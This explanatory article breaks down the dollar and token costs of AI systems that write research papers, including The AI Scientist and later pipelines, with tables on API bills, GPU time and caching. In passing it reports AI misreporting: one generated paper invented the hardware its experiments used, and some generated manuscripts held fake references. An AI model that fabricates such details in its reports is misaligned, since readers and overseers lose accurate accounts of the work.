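# What AI-generated research papers cost in dollars and tokens

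## How an automated pipeline produces a paper and runs up a bill

Since 2024, several research groups have built end-to-end pipelines, AI systems that take a research topic and produce a finished scientific paper, including the idea, experiments, figures and text. Reported costs per paper vary widely. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) lists one system at about $9 a paper and another at about $1,040. The gap is due partly to real differences between systems and partly to which costs people count.

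The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university collaborators, is a useful example because its builders have documented it closely. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, described a first version and put its cost at under $15 a paper. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) described a second version that needs no human-written starting code. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) cover both versions in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, which Sakana AI has since announced was published in *Nature*. The system does machine learning research, where experiments run entirely on computers, so its costs are for computing and people's time.

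### What goes on the bill

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, usually part of a word. Companies that host these models sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send text to a model and receive its reply. They charge per million tokens, at a higher rate for output (the text the model writes) than for input (the text it reads).

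One reviewing system in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of automated peer review, read 403,654 tokens per paper at $1.10 per million and wrote 12,448 tokens at $4.40 per million. Reading cost 44 cents and writing cost 5 cents, even though each written token was four times as expensive, for a total of about 50 cents per review.

Agents tend to produce bills like this. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, lets it use tools such as a code editor or a search engine, and feeds the results back to it. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program resends the relevant history each time and the provider charges for it again. Many providers discount text that the model has recently processed, known as cached input.

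Experiments add a second charge. Training even a small machine-learning model usually involves running a graphics processor (GPU), and this use is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour, so eight processors running for twelve hours use 96 GPU-hours. The remaining cost is human work, which doesn't appear on an API invoice.

### One paper through the template-based version

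The 2024 version starts from a template, a small working experiment that a human has written or adapted. Lu and colleagues followed one paper in detail, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising". Its template trains a diffusion model, which generates data by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To keep the experiments cheap, the data are only points on a plane, arranged in shapes such as a circle or a dinosaur. Before the run began, people had picked the topic, modified and tuned a public codebase, supplied plotting code and written one or two seed ideas. People have to repeat this work for every new topic area, because each needs its own template.

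The pipeline first generates ideas. A language model receives the template code and the ideas it has already produced, and returns a new idea with a title, an experimental plan and scores for interest, feasibility and novelty. It has up to three rounds to refine each idea. The sixth iteration produced the dual-scale idea, which was to split the denoising network into two branches, one for overall structure and one for local detail, and have the network learn how to weight them. The model scored the idea 9 out of 10 for interest and 8 for novelty. A novelty search followed, in which the model could send up to ten queries to Semantic Scholar, an online index of academic papers, and read the abstracts returned. All of these steps use tokens, and the prompt grows a little with each idea added to the list.

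The system then writes the code with Aider, an open-source coding assistant that passes files and instructions to a language model and applies the edits it returns. Aider plans up to five experiments and runs them in order, reading the results of each before it writes the next. For the dual-scale paper, it added the second branch, got weak early results and reworked the part of the network that sets the weights. When code crashes or exceeds the two-hour limit, the system sends the error message back to the model for repair, up to four times per experiment. A crash therefore uses tokens as well as processor time. If the code never works, the money spent on the idea produces no paper.

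This version uses little processor time. Lu and colleagues ran around fifty ideas in about twelve hours on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs, which comes to 96 GPU-hours, or just under two per idea. They called the cost of the experiments negligible and said most of the total came from API charges for coding and writing. They also noted that the experiments left much of the hardware idle and would probably have taken about as long on cheaper processors. Whether the cost is negligible for someone else running the system depends on what they pay per GPU-hour.

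To make figures, Aider edits the plotting script and writes a note on what each plot shows. The 2024 system could not process images, so it could not check whether the plots were readable. The bill for this step again covers tokens, plus a few minutes of computing time.

To write the paper, Aider fills in a blank conference template section by section. The model receives all the earlier sections each time, so the user pays for it to process the introduction again when it writes the conclusion. Up to twenty rounds of literature search supply the references. A further pass trims repetition, and up to five rounds of correction deal with formatting errors that stop the document from compiling. The dual-scale paper ran to eleven pages with nine references. It said the experiments used V100 GPUs, an older model, but they had run on H100s. The system had no information about the hardware and made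 the detail up. Cost estimates therefore have to come from invoices and logs, because the manuscript may misreport the resources used.

The last stage is an automated review, in which a language model reads the text of the finished manuscript, but not the code or logs, and fills in a conference review form. The 2024 reviewer produced five reviews and merged them into one, at a reported 25 to 50 cents per review. It gave the dual-scale paper 5 out of 10 and recommended rejection.

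The pipeline ends there, but *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts answering reviewers and revising the paper as a separate stage of research, followed by making posters, slides and talks. A human author's hours often include some of this work, which matters when comparing them with the pipeline's cost.

### The template-free version

The 2025 version no longer uses human-written starting code. It begins with something closer to a grant abstract, checks the literature while it forms the idea, and writes the experiment from scratch. It can also download public datasets. People no longer have to build a template for each topic, but the model has more to do because it must get a whole experiment working.

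The system handles that burden by searching a tree of experiments instead of following a single line of them. Each node in the tree is one attempt, with its own plan, script, results and figures. The model writes the code for a node and the system runs it, marking the node as buggy if the code fails. If the code runs, a model that can read images inspects the plots, and a missing legend or a misleading axis also makes the node buggy. The system then picks several nodes to extend at once, and tries to repair the buggy ones and improve the working ones. A language model judges which working nodes look most promising.

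The search has four stages: getting a basic prototype to run, tuning its settings, running the main research plan, and removing components one at a time to see which matter (an ablation study). The best node from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. The pipeline repeats selected experiments with different random seeds to calculate averages and error bars.

For the papers they submitted to peer review, Yamada and colleagues (2026) allotted 21 nodes to the first stage and 12 to each of the others. That allows 57 attempts, each with up to an hour of experiment time, compared with at most five experiments (and their retries) in the older design. Because nodes run in parallel, a paper takes from several hours up to a limit of 15. The system is designed to try many branches and discard those that don't work, so much of the work may never reach the manuscript, and a paper's length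 is a poor guide to its cost.

The token bill is also harder to add up, because different models do different jobs and each has its own price per million tokens. In the configuration of *AI Scientist-v2* Yamada and colleagues describe in 2026, OpenAI's o3 generates ideas and criticises code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, GPT-4o looks at figures and o4-mini does the reviewing. A blogger's guide to the software gives a rough breakdown for one run: a few dollars for ideas, $15 to $20 for experiments and about $5 for writing.

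Yamada and colleagues (2025) report that they still set the theme, chose which ideas to pursue, ran the full pipeline several times on each idea with different random seeds, and picked the best manuscript from each batch. They did not edit the code or the text. In a later paper, they explain that without this filtering the pipeline would still have produced the same manuscripts, along with many others, at a higher total cost.

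### Conference and workshop standards

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The two most relevant here are ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems). Several researchers review each submission. Under ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide, they consider what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the evidence supports the claims, and how much the result matters. Authors can reply and revise, and reviewers can change their ratings. An area chair, who oversees a group of papers, weighs the reviews and discussion.

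Each reviewer also gives an overall score out of 10. The NeurIPS and ICLR scales look alike but differ in ways that can mislead. The NeurIPS labels below come from *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), and the ICLR labels come from *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026).

| Score | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR, scale in use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Award quality | Strong accept, should be highlighted |
| 9 | Very strong accept | not available |
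| 8 | Strong accept | Accept, good paper |
| 7 | Accept | not available |
| 6 | Weak accept | Marginally above the threshold |
| 5 | Borderline accept | Marginally below the threshold |
| 4 | Borderline reject | not available |
| 3 | Reject | Reject, not good enough |
| 2 | Strong reject | not available |
| 1 | Very strong reject | Strong reject |

Sakana's automated reviewer follows the NeurIPS form, on which a 5 leans towards acceptance, whereas a 5 on the ICLR scale leans towards rejection. Lu and colleagues set their own cut-off at 6, roughly the average score of an accepted paper. ICLR changed its scale again for 2026, to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

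A score near the cut-off is weak evidence about a single paper. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) modelled ICLR 2026 decisions by ranking papers on their average rating. In that model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their rating by one step.

Conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on narrower themes. Workshops accept preliminary work and short papers, and their bar is lower. The AI Scientist team submitted to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop for informative negative results. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions and the main conference accepted 32%, so what "passed peer review" means depends on which of them accepted the paper.

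Acceptance rates depend on which submissions are counted. ICLR (2026) reports a rate of 27.4% for its latest conference, which is 5,355 acceptances divided by all 19,525 valid submissions. The rate rises to 38.9% when it excludes papers that authors withdrew or that the organisers rejected without a full review.

### Three costs that are easy to confuse

The choice of denominator matters even more for the cost of a paper. The simplest measure is the cost per completed paper, which is total spending divided by the number of finished manuscripts, good or bad:

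cost per completed paper = total spending ÷ finished manuscripts

The cost per passing paper keeps the same spending, failures included, and divides it by the number of papers that meet a stated bar, such as a workshop's or a main conference's:

cost per passing paper = total spending ÷ manuscripts that meet the bar

The cost per researcher-hour equivalent goes a step further and asks what the pipeline charges for an hour of the human work it replaces:

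cost per researcher-hour equivalent = cost per passing paper ÷ human hours to produce a comparable paper

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipeline spends $1,000 to finish 100 manuscripts, and five meet the bar. Each completed paper costs $10, and each passing paper costs $200. If a researcher would need 200 hours to write a comparable passing paper, the pipeline costs $1 per hour of equivalent human work. Dividing $10 by 200 hours would give five cents, but that would count each of the 95 failed papers as 200 hours of work too. If only one manuscript met a stricter bar, a passing paper would cost $1,000. The hourly cost would rise to $5, or less if a paper of that standard would also take a researcher longer to write.

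The hours in the last formula are hours of human work. An agent-hour is one hour of running time for one AI agent. A pipeline that runs for 15 hours has used 15 hours of machine time, and the human work it replaces has to be estimated separately.

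## What the fifteen-dollar figure counts

The best-known price for an AI-generated paper is the $15 that Lu and colleagues reported for the 2024 version of The AI Scientist. They give it as less than $15 in the abstract, about $15 in the introduction, and $10 to $15 in the results. They divided the total cost of their runs by the number of completed papers, so the figure includes the cost of tokens spent on ideas that failed during those runs. It leaves out most other spending, as their tables show.

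### Rebuilding the figure from the run totals

The results cover twelve runs, in which four language models each worked on three topics. Two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, are available only through paid APIs. The other two, DeepSeek Coder and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, are open-weight models, which anyone can download, although the published code also calls them through paid services. In each run, the model received one or two seed ideas and generated 50 more.

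One topic was the diffusion template from the dual-scale paper. Another was language modelling, in which the system modifies a small network that learns to predict the next character in Shakespeare and other texts. The last was grokking, a poorly understood effect in which a network suddenly starts to get new examples right, long after its performance on the training data has levelled off.

Sonnet's run on the diffusion topic began with 51 ideas, of which 49 passed the model's own novelty check. Experiments worked for 38, and all 38 became papers. The run cost about $250, or $6.58 per paper. GPT-4o's run began with the same number of ideas but cost about $300 and produced only 16 papers, at $18.75 each. The table gives the cost per paper for every run, with the average score from the 2024 automated reviewer.

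| Topic | Model | Ideas | Finished papers | Run total | Cost per paper | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 51 | 38 | $250 | $6.58 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion | GPT-4o | 51 | 16 | $300 | $18.75 | 3.70 |
| Diffusion | DeepSeek Coder | 51 | 31 | $10 | $0.32 | 3.32 |
| Diffusion | Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 21 | $120 | $5.71 | 2.30 |
| Language modelling | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 52 | 20 | $250 | $12.50 | 4.05 |
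| Language modelling | GPT-4o | 52 | 16 | $300 | $18.75 | 3.25 |
| Language modelling | DeepSeek Coder | 52 | 23 | $10 | $0.43 | 3.21 |
| Language modelling | Llama 3.1 405B | 52 | 21 | $120 | $5.71 | 2.31 |
| Grokking | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 51 | 25 | $250 | $10.00 | 3.44 |
| Grokking | GPT-4o | 51 | 13 | $300 | $23.08 | 2.92 |
| Grokking | DeepSeek Coder | 51 | 36 | $10 | $0.28 | 3.13 |
| Grokking | Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 30 | $120 | $4.00 | 2.00 |

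Each model's cost per idea hardly changes between topics. An idea cost just under $5 with Sonnet, just under $6 with GPT-4o, a little over $2 with Llama and about 20 cents with DeepSeek. The cost per paper varies because the share of ideas that become papers differs between topics. Sonnet finished 38 papers on diffusion but only 20 on language modelling, so each language modelling paper cost nearly twice as much.

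Many of GPT-4o's papers failed after the experiments had already been paid for. On language modelling, 30 of its ideas got through the experiments but only 16 became papers. The model often made errors in LaTeX, the typesetting language for scientific papers, that stopped the document from compiling. If all 30 had become papers for the same total cost, each would have cost $10.

The run totals look like rounded estimates. Sonnet wrote almost twice as many papers on diffusion as on language modelling, and writing uses tokens, yet both runs cost "~$250". The figures in the table are therefore not accurate to the cent. Rounding matters most for DeepSeek. If its true total was between $5 and $15, a diffusion paper cost between 16 and 48 cents.

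It is unclear which of these runs the headline figure is based on. All twelve together made 290 papers for $2,040, or about $7 each. Sonnet papers averaged $9 and GPT-4o papers $20. Pooling those two models gives 128 papers for $1,650, or $12.89 each, which is within the reported $10 to $15 and may be how the team calculated it. Lu and colleagues make a more careful claim in the question-and-answer page published with their code, where they put the cost at typically less than $15 per paper with Claude Sonnet 3.5. The cost per paper was below $15 in all three Sonnet runs but in none of the GPT-4o runs.

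Sonnet turned 83 of its 154 ideas into papers, and the four models together turned 290 of 616 into papers, so the abstract is also imprecise when it describes each idea as becoming a full paper for under $15.

### What the money bought

The mean scores run from 2.00 to 4.05 on the NeurIPS scale, where 3 is a reject and 4 a borderline reject. Higher spending came with a better score in some comparisons but not in others. Sonnet's papers scored highest on every topic, and when the team read the papers themselves, they ranked Sonnet's first and GPT-4o's second. But the automated reviewer scored DeepSeek's papers within 0.4 points of GPT-4o's on every topic, and higher on grokking, although GPT-4o's cost 43 to 83 times as much. Llama's papers cost far more than DeepSeek's and scored about a point lower.

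Cost per finished paper is also a weak measure, because Lu and colleagues count any manuscript that compiles as complete. They note that papers from DeepSeek and Llama often lacked sections or results, so a 32-cent paper may be missing some of its content.

Very few manuscripts reached the team's cut-off of 6. The highest score in eleven of the twelve runs was 5 or lower, and only Sonnet's diffusion run contained a 6. The authors write that "a few" of Sonnet's papers passed the threshold. If "a few" means three, the $250 run cost about $83 per passing paper, more than twelve times the run's cost per completed paper.

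In 2026, Yamada and colleagues published new tables for the same twelve runs, with scores from a newer automated reviewer built on OpenAI's o4-mini. The tables kept the same dollar total for each run. Ten of the twelve paper counts fell slightly, bringing the total from 290 to 269 and raising the average cost per paper from about $7.00 to $7.60. The scores fell more sharply. The mean for Sonnet's diffusion papers went from 3.82 to 2.97, and the highest score in any run was 5. No paper reached the passing score of 6, so the $2,040 total can't be converted into a cost per passing paper. The two reviewers are different models and may differ in strictness, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

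### Adding the processors

The totals are in effect API bills and exclude the cost of processors. Each 12-hour run used 96 GPU-hours on H100 processors, yet the total for a DeepSeek run was only about $10. If that included the processors, they would have cost about ten cents an hour each, even with nothing spent on tokens.

To see what the processors would add, assume that an H100 rents for $3 an hour. This price is an assumption chosen for the arithmetic, and a reader can substitute another:

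added cost per paper = 96 × hourly price ÷ papers finished in the run

At $3 an hour, processor time for a run costs $288, which is more than Sonnet's entire API bill. Including it adds $7.58 to the cost of each of Sonnet's diffusion papers, raising it from $6.58 to $14.16. It adds $9.29 to the cost of each of DeepSeek's, raising it from $0.32 to $9.61.

Lu and colleagues reasonably reply that cheaper GPUs would probably have done as well. Suppose one rents for 50 cents an hour, also an assumption, and does the work in the same 12 hours. The next table combines the three topics for each model.

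| Model | Finished papers | API bill per paper | With processors at $3 an hour | With processors at $0.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 83 | $9.04 | $19.45 | $10.77 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | $20.00 | $39.20 | $23.20 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 90 | $0.33 | $9.93 | $1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72 | $5.00 | $17.00 | $7.00 |

The $15 claim holds for Sonnet with cheap processors but not with rented H100s. The team called the cost of experiments negligible, but processors would account for 22% of all spending across the twelve runs at 50 cents an hour, and 63% at $3. The team's description fits a laboratory that already owns the machines and doesn't charge for their use. Processor time affects DeepSeek's total most, making up more than four fifths of it even at the lower price. Users can't readily avoid the expense by doing without GPUs, because an ordinary computer would probably be infeasibly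 slow, according to the instructions published with the code.

The 12-hour figure itself looks sound. Twelve runs of 12 hours take six days, which fits the authors' statement that they produced hundreds of papers in a week, largely on one eight-processor machine.

### Reviews and templates

The totals probably leave out the automated reviews as well. The 2024 reviewer ran on GPT-4o and cost 25 to 50 cents per review, whichever model had written the paper. Reviewing DeepSeek's 36 grokking papers once each would have cost $9 to $18, compared with a total of about $10 for the run, so a single review could cost more than the paper. Leaving out the reviews makes little difference to the totals for Sonnet or GPT-4o.

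These figures exclude the cost of the human-written templates. Each new topic needs code, seed ideas, a task description and a LaTeX file with suitable references. Someone must also run the unmodified experiment on the machine the system will use, so that running times can be compared fairly.

Writing a template is a fixed cost, so the price per paper depends on how often people reuse it. In a made-up example, 20 hours of work at $50 an hour costs $1,000. That adds about $26 to each of Sonnet's 38 diffusion papers, four times the API bill, or a little over $9 each if spread over the 106 diffusion papers from all four models. Outside contributors have since added templates for infectious disease modelling, quantum chemistry, earthquake prediction and other subjects, so a later user may find one that someone else has already written. When outside researchers reran the template-based system,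 they paid about $6 a paper, close to the lower Sonnet figure.

### The version without templates

The 2025 version, in which Yamada and colleagues removed the template, has higher computing costs and can run for up to 15 hours per paper. The dollar figures come from second-hand descriptions of the software. SourcePulse's *AI-Scientist-v2 by SakanaAI*, a software catalogue entry, gives $15 to $20 per run for the experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The blogger's guide *AI Scientist-v2* gives the same range and adds a few dollars for ideas and about $5 for writing. Both probably took the number from the project's code repository, so they don't independently confirm it.

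If "a few dollars" means two to five, a run costs $22 to $30 in API charges. Each run works on one idea and may fail, so the fair comparison is with the 2024 cost per idea. With Sonnet, the older system cost just under $5 per idea, so the newer one costs roughly four to six times as much per attempt. The cost per paper is higher still when it takes several runs to get a usable manuscript.

These figures also leave out the cost of processors, which can matter more here than in 2024. If all 57 experiments in the search used their full hour on a single H100, the run would need 57 GPU-hours, or $171 at the assumed $3 per GPU-hour. That is a rough ceiling, since code that crashes stops early and many experiments finish sooner. A run that kept one processor busy for five hours would add only $15. The actual cost depends on how many processors the user rents and for how long, so it can't be calculated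 from the running time alone.

In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Yamada and colleagues repeat the $10 to $15 figure for the template-based version, along with the unchanged run totals, and describe the template-free version's budget in hours and numbers of experiments.

The $15 to $20 estimate also applies to an older setup. The 2026 configuration uses newer models and allows 20,000 tokens per reply for writing code, up from 8,192. When the team compared language models, they allowed 64 to 72 experiments per run, up from 57. The model may not reach these limits, and token prices differ between models, so the newer setup could cost more or less than the old one.

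Users can also choose how much to spend. The team varied the number of experiments in the last two stages from 4 to 32, generated six papers at each setting and had the automated reviewer score every paper five times. Scores rose with the number of experiments, so a cheaper setting will probably produce weaker papers. A price for this system therefore means little unless the number of experiments is also given.

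### How the figure lost its conditions

Coverage began to drop the conditions within days of the 2024 release. Import AI (2024), a newsletter, gave $10 to $15 as the "total cost per paper". SiliconANGLE (2024), a technology news site, reported $15 "based on the computing resources it uses", although the totals leave out the processors. The Decoder reported less than $15 for a complete paper in each of the three research areas. That is true of Sonnet's API bill, but GPT-4o's came to at least $18.75 a paper on every topic.

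Later reference pages repeat the number. Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry *AI Scientist (Sakana)* correctly attributes the figure of about $15 to the first version, but places it next to the claim that papers exceeded a top conference's acceptance threshold. Even the system's own reviewer scored almost none of the papers in the price calculation above that threshold.

VIPS, an educational site, lists a cost of about $15 per paper as of April 2026, in the same table as the paper accepted by the ICLR 2025 workshop. This appears to be the 2024 figure, which was for the system that relied on human-written templates. The accepted paper came from the template-free system, where the experiments alone cost about $15 to $20 per run.

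## Turning token counts into dollars

The $250 run totals for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the $15 to $20 for a run of the newer AI Scientist are both API bills, and providers calculate such bills in much the same way. OpenAI multiplies the tokens in each category by the rate for that category and adds up the results:

API cost = (fresh input × its price) + (cached input × its price) + (output × its price)

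Fresh input is input that doesn't qualify for the discount for cached text. Some providers also charge for storing text in the cache. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store it for five minutes and twice that normal price to store it for an hour.

The discount applies only while the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same. If a program edits something near the start, the provider has to process everything after the edit again at the higher price. Removing old text can therefore raise the bill even though it lowers the token count, and *Context Has a Price* (2026) notes that papers seldom report the prices needed to tell whether it does. Switching models also loses the discount, because the new model has no cache of the conversation and must process all of it from scratch (Kumar, *TurnCost*, 2026).

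### Why agents read far more than they write

Each call an agent makes to its model is one turn, and the model rereads the whole conversation every time. If every turn adds d tokens, the model reads d tokens on the first turn, 2d on the second and n × d on turn n. The total is:

input tokens = d × (1 + 2 + ... + n) = d × n(n + 1)/2, or about d × n²/2

Suppose an agent takes 200 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens. The conversation ends up 200,000 tokens long, but the model processes about 20 million input tokens in total because it rereads the conversation at every turn. At an illustrative price of $5 per million input tokens, that costs about $100 without caching.

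With caching, each new token costs the full price only once, or $1 for 200,000 tokens. The other 19.9 million tokens are rereads, which cost $9.95 at a tenth of the full price, for a total of about $11. Output would add $1 if the model wrote 200 of the 1,000 tokens in each turn, at $25 per million.

The next table changes the number of turns and keeps the same prices.

| Conversation | Input tokens | Without caching | With caching |
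|---|---|---|---|
| 200 turns | 20.1 million | $100.50 | $10.95 |
| 400 turns | 80.2 million | $401.00 | $41.90 |
| Ten separate conversations of 20 turns | 2.1 million | $10.50 | $1.95 |

Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the cost, with or without caching. Splitting the work into ten conversations cuts the cost by more than 80%, although a real agent would save somewhat less because it would have to reread whatever it still needed from the earlier work.

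Kumar found a similar pattern in 600 published records of coding agents at work. The number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost (measured on a logarithmic scale), and the average size of tool results explained 4%. The number of turns is also hard to predict. In *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026), the same task with the same settings took from 7 to 18 turns.

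### Checking the arithmetic against logs

The $11 figure assumes that 99% of the input comes from the cache. Some coding agents reach that level. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports a company's usage log in which 99.3% of the 15.31 billion input tokens were cache reads, and caching cut the estimated bill by 88.6%. Kumar simulated near-ideal caching for the 600 records and got a cache share of 98.6%. Charging the full price for all input would have overstated the cost of those records about sevenfold.

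Academic work may involve less reuse. In *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research*, Alzahrani (2026) logged one physician-scientist's agents as they helped with manuscripts, teaching, software and administration. Cache reads made up 82.9% of all tokens from May 1 to 25, and 90.5% of 694 million tokens over the whole period to December 2. Even small changes in this share matter because fresh tokens cost ten times as much as cached ones in the example. The 200-turn conversation would cost about $25 with the May mix of fresh and cached input, or about $18 with the mix for the whole period, instead of $11.

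The log covers several providers and many kinds of work, so it doesn't provide a typical rate for writing papers. It does show that a cost estimate shouldn't assume near-perfect caching.

Conversations also grow more slowly in practice than the formula implies. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The average number of cached tokens per turn rose 5.3-fold, from 70,000 in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last. In the 200-turn example, the amount read per turn would grow about eighteenfold over the same span. Much of the difference is probably because real sessions start with instructions and tool descriptions already in the prompt, and because the software summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

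The tokens in their log are also easy to miscount. The model read about 260 cached tokens for every token it wrote, and the API's input field covers only uncached text, which was 0.017% of the total. Adding the input and output fields would therefore count just 0.38% of the tokens. Charging the full input price for every token would overstate the cost.

Token counts can also be wrong when an agent hands work to subagents, which are separate assistants with their own conversations. The main session's log recorded only each subagent's last call, so it undercounted the subagents' tokens by a factor of ten.

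### Two pipelines that publish their token counts

*Prompt-to-Paper* (Kamran, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.80 million tokens and $0.31 per manuscript across five papers. Its pipeline is designed for bioinformatics, the computational analysis of biological data. It searches the literature, writes and runs analysis code, drafts the paper and then improves it over 60 rounds. Every tenth round, it reruns the experiments with a better script. It uses only low-cost models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

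The token counts are estimates. The software divides the number of characters in each prompt and response by four, a common rule of thumb for English that is less reliable for code and formulas. This method would also miss any reasoning the model does outside its visible reply, which providers normally bill as output. In all five cases the cost works out at about 17 cents per million tokens, so it appears to cover only tokens, not the cloud computer that ran each job for about two hours.

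Kamran and colleagues describe the system as 49 times cheaper than The AI Scientist (2024), which matches the latter's headline figure of $15 per paper. But when Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist on a DeepSeek model, its papers cost between 28 and 43 cents in API charges, so most of the gap probably comes from the choice of model.

One human reviewer gave the five inexpensive manuscripts an average of 7 out of 10 but noted fake references in two of them. The pipeline's check had found no bad citations, because it tests only whether each citation number matches an entry in the list of retrieved papers.

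Spark-to-Paper runs inside Claude Code as a set of thirteen skills, which are reusable instructions for tasks such as planning, finding citations and running experiments. *Spark-to-Paper* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 11.9 million tokens, $8.10 and 3.2 hours per manuscript over eight topics, with costs taken from execution logs. That is 26 times the cost of a Prompt-to-Paper manuscript, because Spark-to-Paper used 6.6 times as many tokens and each token cost about four times as much on average.

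To measure what each quality check adds, they also planted 36 unsupported claims in the source material, generated papers with more and more checks switched on, and counted how many claims the system caught. The baseline was a draft written in a single pass with no checks.

| Configuration | Planted claims caught | Tokens added | Cost added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass draft | 5 of 36 | 0.11 million in total | $0.66 in total |
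| With checks on citations, results and files | 25 of 36 | 8.1 million | $5.30 |
| With self-review after each edit | 29 of 36 | 1.1 million | $0.60 |
| With adversarial review of the whole paper | 33 of 36 | 2.6 million | $1.60 |

The draft accounts for less than a tenth of the final cost. Most of the money goes to checking and revising it. The first set of checks is the most expensive and the most useful, catching 20 more claims for $5.30, or about 27 cents each. Self-review caught four more at 15 cents each, and adversarial review another four at 40 cents each. These counts are small, and the added costs come from only three topics, so the ranking could easily change with more data.

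The full system uses about 108 times as many tokens as the single-pass draft but costs only 12 times as much, so the average price falls from $6 to $0.68 per million tokens. The likely explanation is that the full system rereads a lot of text, which is billed at a lower price, though Qian and colleagues don't separate fresh, cached and output tokens in these results. A single-pass draft has little to reread, and a larger share of its tokens is expensive output.

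### Subscriptions and list prices

Many people use coding agents through a monthly subscription, so they can pay far less than the list price of the tokens they use. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, give both figures for Theo, a system that translates mathematics into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They paid about $1,200 for six months of a $200-a-month plan. At list price, the same usage would have cost $13,681, more than eleven times as much.

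Theo formalized the main theorems of seven existing research papers rather than writing new ones, so neither amount is the price of generating a paper. But they show how much the cost can differ between the two ways of paying. The project wrote 49.7 million tokens and read 14.7 billion from the cache, nearly 300 for each token written. In the two most recent runs, about 95% of the list-price cost came from storing and reading cached text. The cost per formalized paper ranged from $438 to $4,527 at list price.

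The size of the discount depends on how the subscriber uses the plan. When the team tested Theo on 32 problems from a university mathematics competition, they used about $150 worth of their subscription for work that would have cost $939 at list price, a ratio of about six instead of eleven.

The subscription figure is the right one for reporting what a particular team spent. The list price is more useful for comparing pipelines because another team can reproduce it from the token counts. It is also safer for estimating the cost of a much larger project, because a subscription has a limited allowance and the provider can change the terms. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that subscriptions suit products whose users consume a predictable number of tokens, which isn't true of agents. They expect charging by usage to remain the most practical option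 until agents' costs are easier to predict.

### Prices in November 2026

The list prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* as of November 21, 2026, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* as of November 23. The last column gives the input cost of the 200-turn conversation with caching. It excludes the extra charge for storing text, which would add at most 50 cents with the shortest storage option.

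| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | 200-turn example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $5.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $21.90 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $2.39 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.22 |

GPT-6 Astra's prices for fresh input and output are only 25% higher than Claude Fable 5.2's, but the conversation costs almost four times as much with Astra because its cached price is a tenth of its fresh price, while Fable's is a fortieth. For a long agent run, the cached price can matter more than the input and output prices that companies usually advertise.

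The comparison assumes that both models would use the same number of tokens, which is unlikely because models divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic says the method it introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 may produce up to 35% more tokens than its earlier one for the same text. If the price per token stayed the same, that text would cost up to 35% more.

Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same work. When Bai and colleagues gave eight models the same 500 coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The gap remained on tasks that all the models solved, so it wasn't only because some models spent longer on hard problems.

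### Why cheaper tokens may not mean cheaper papers

The price of tokens from models of a given ability has fallen quickly. *The second half of harness design* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a drop from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024 for a model at the level of GPT-3.5. If pipelines still used the same models in the same way, their papers would now cost almost nothing.

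Builders tend to spend the savings from price cuts on better models and longer runs. Because input tokens grow with the square of the number of turns, a modest increase in length can cancel a price cut. Anthropic cut its prices by 20% between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, but an agent that takes about 12% more turns would use up the whole saving on input. If the price halves and the number of turns doubles, the input cost doubles.

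Spark-to-Paper's checks are worth the extra tokens. Token prices would have to fall by more than 90% before the full system cost as little as a single-pass draft does today. Prompt-to-Paper made a similar choice when it went from 20 rounds of improvement to 60 and added repeated experiments. Its cost rose, but its average gain on its own 100-point quality score went from 1.66 points to 17.96. The research pipeline FARS was at the high end of token use, with 11.4 billion tokens in total.

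Using more tokens doesn't always improve results. Bai and colleagues ran each coding task four times with each model and found that the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy improved a little from the cheapest runs to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. The models also predicted their own token use poorly and consistently underestimated it.

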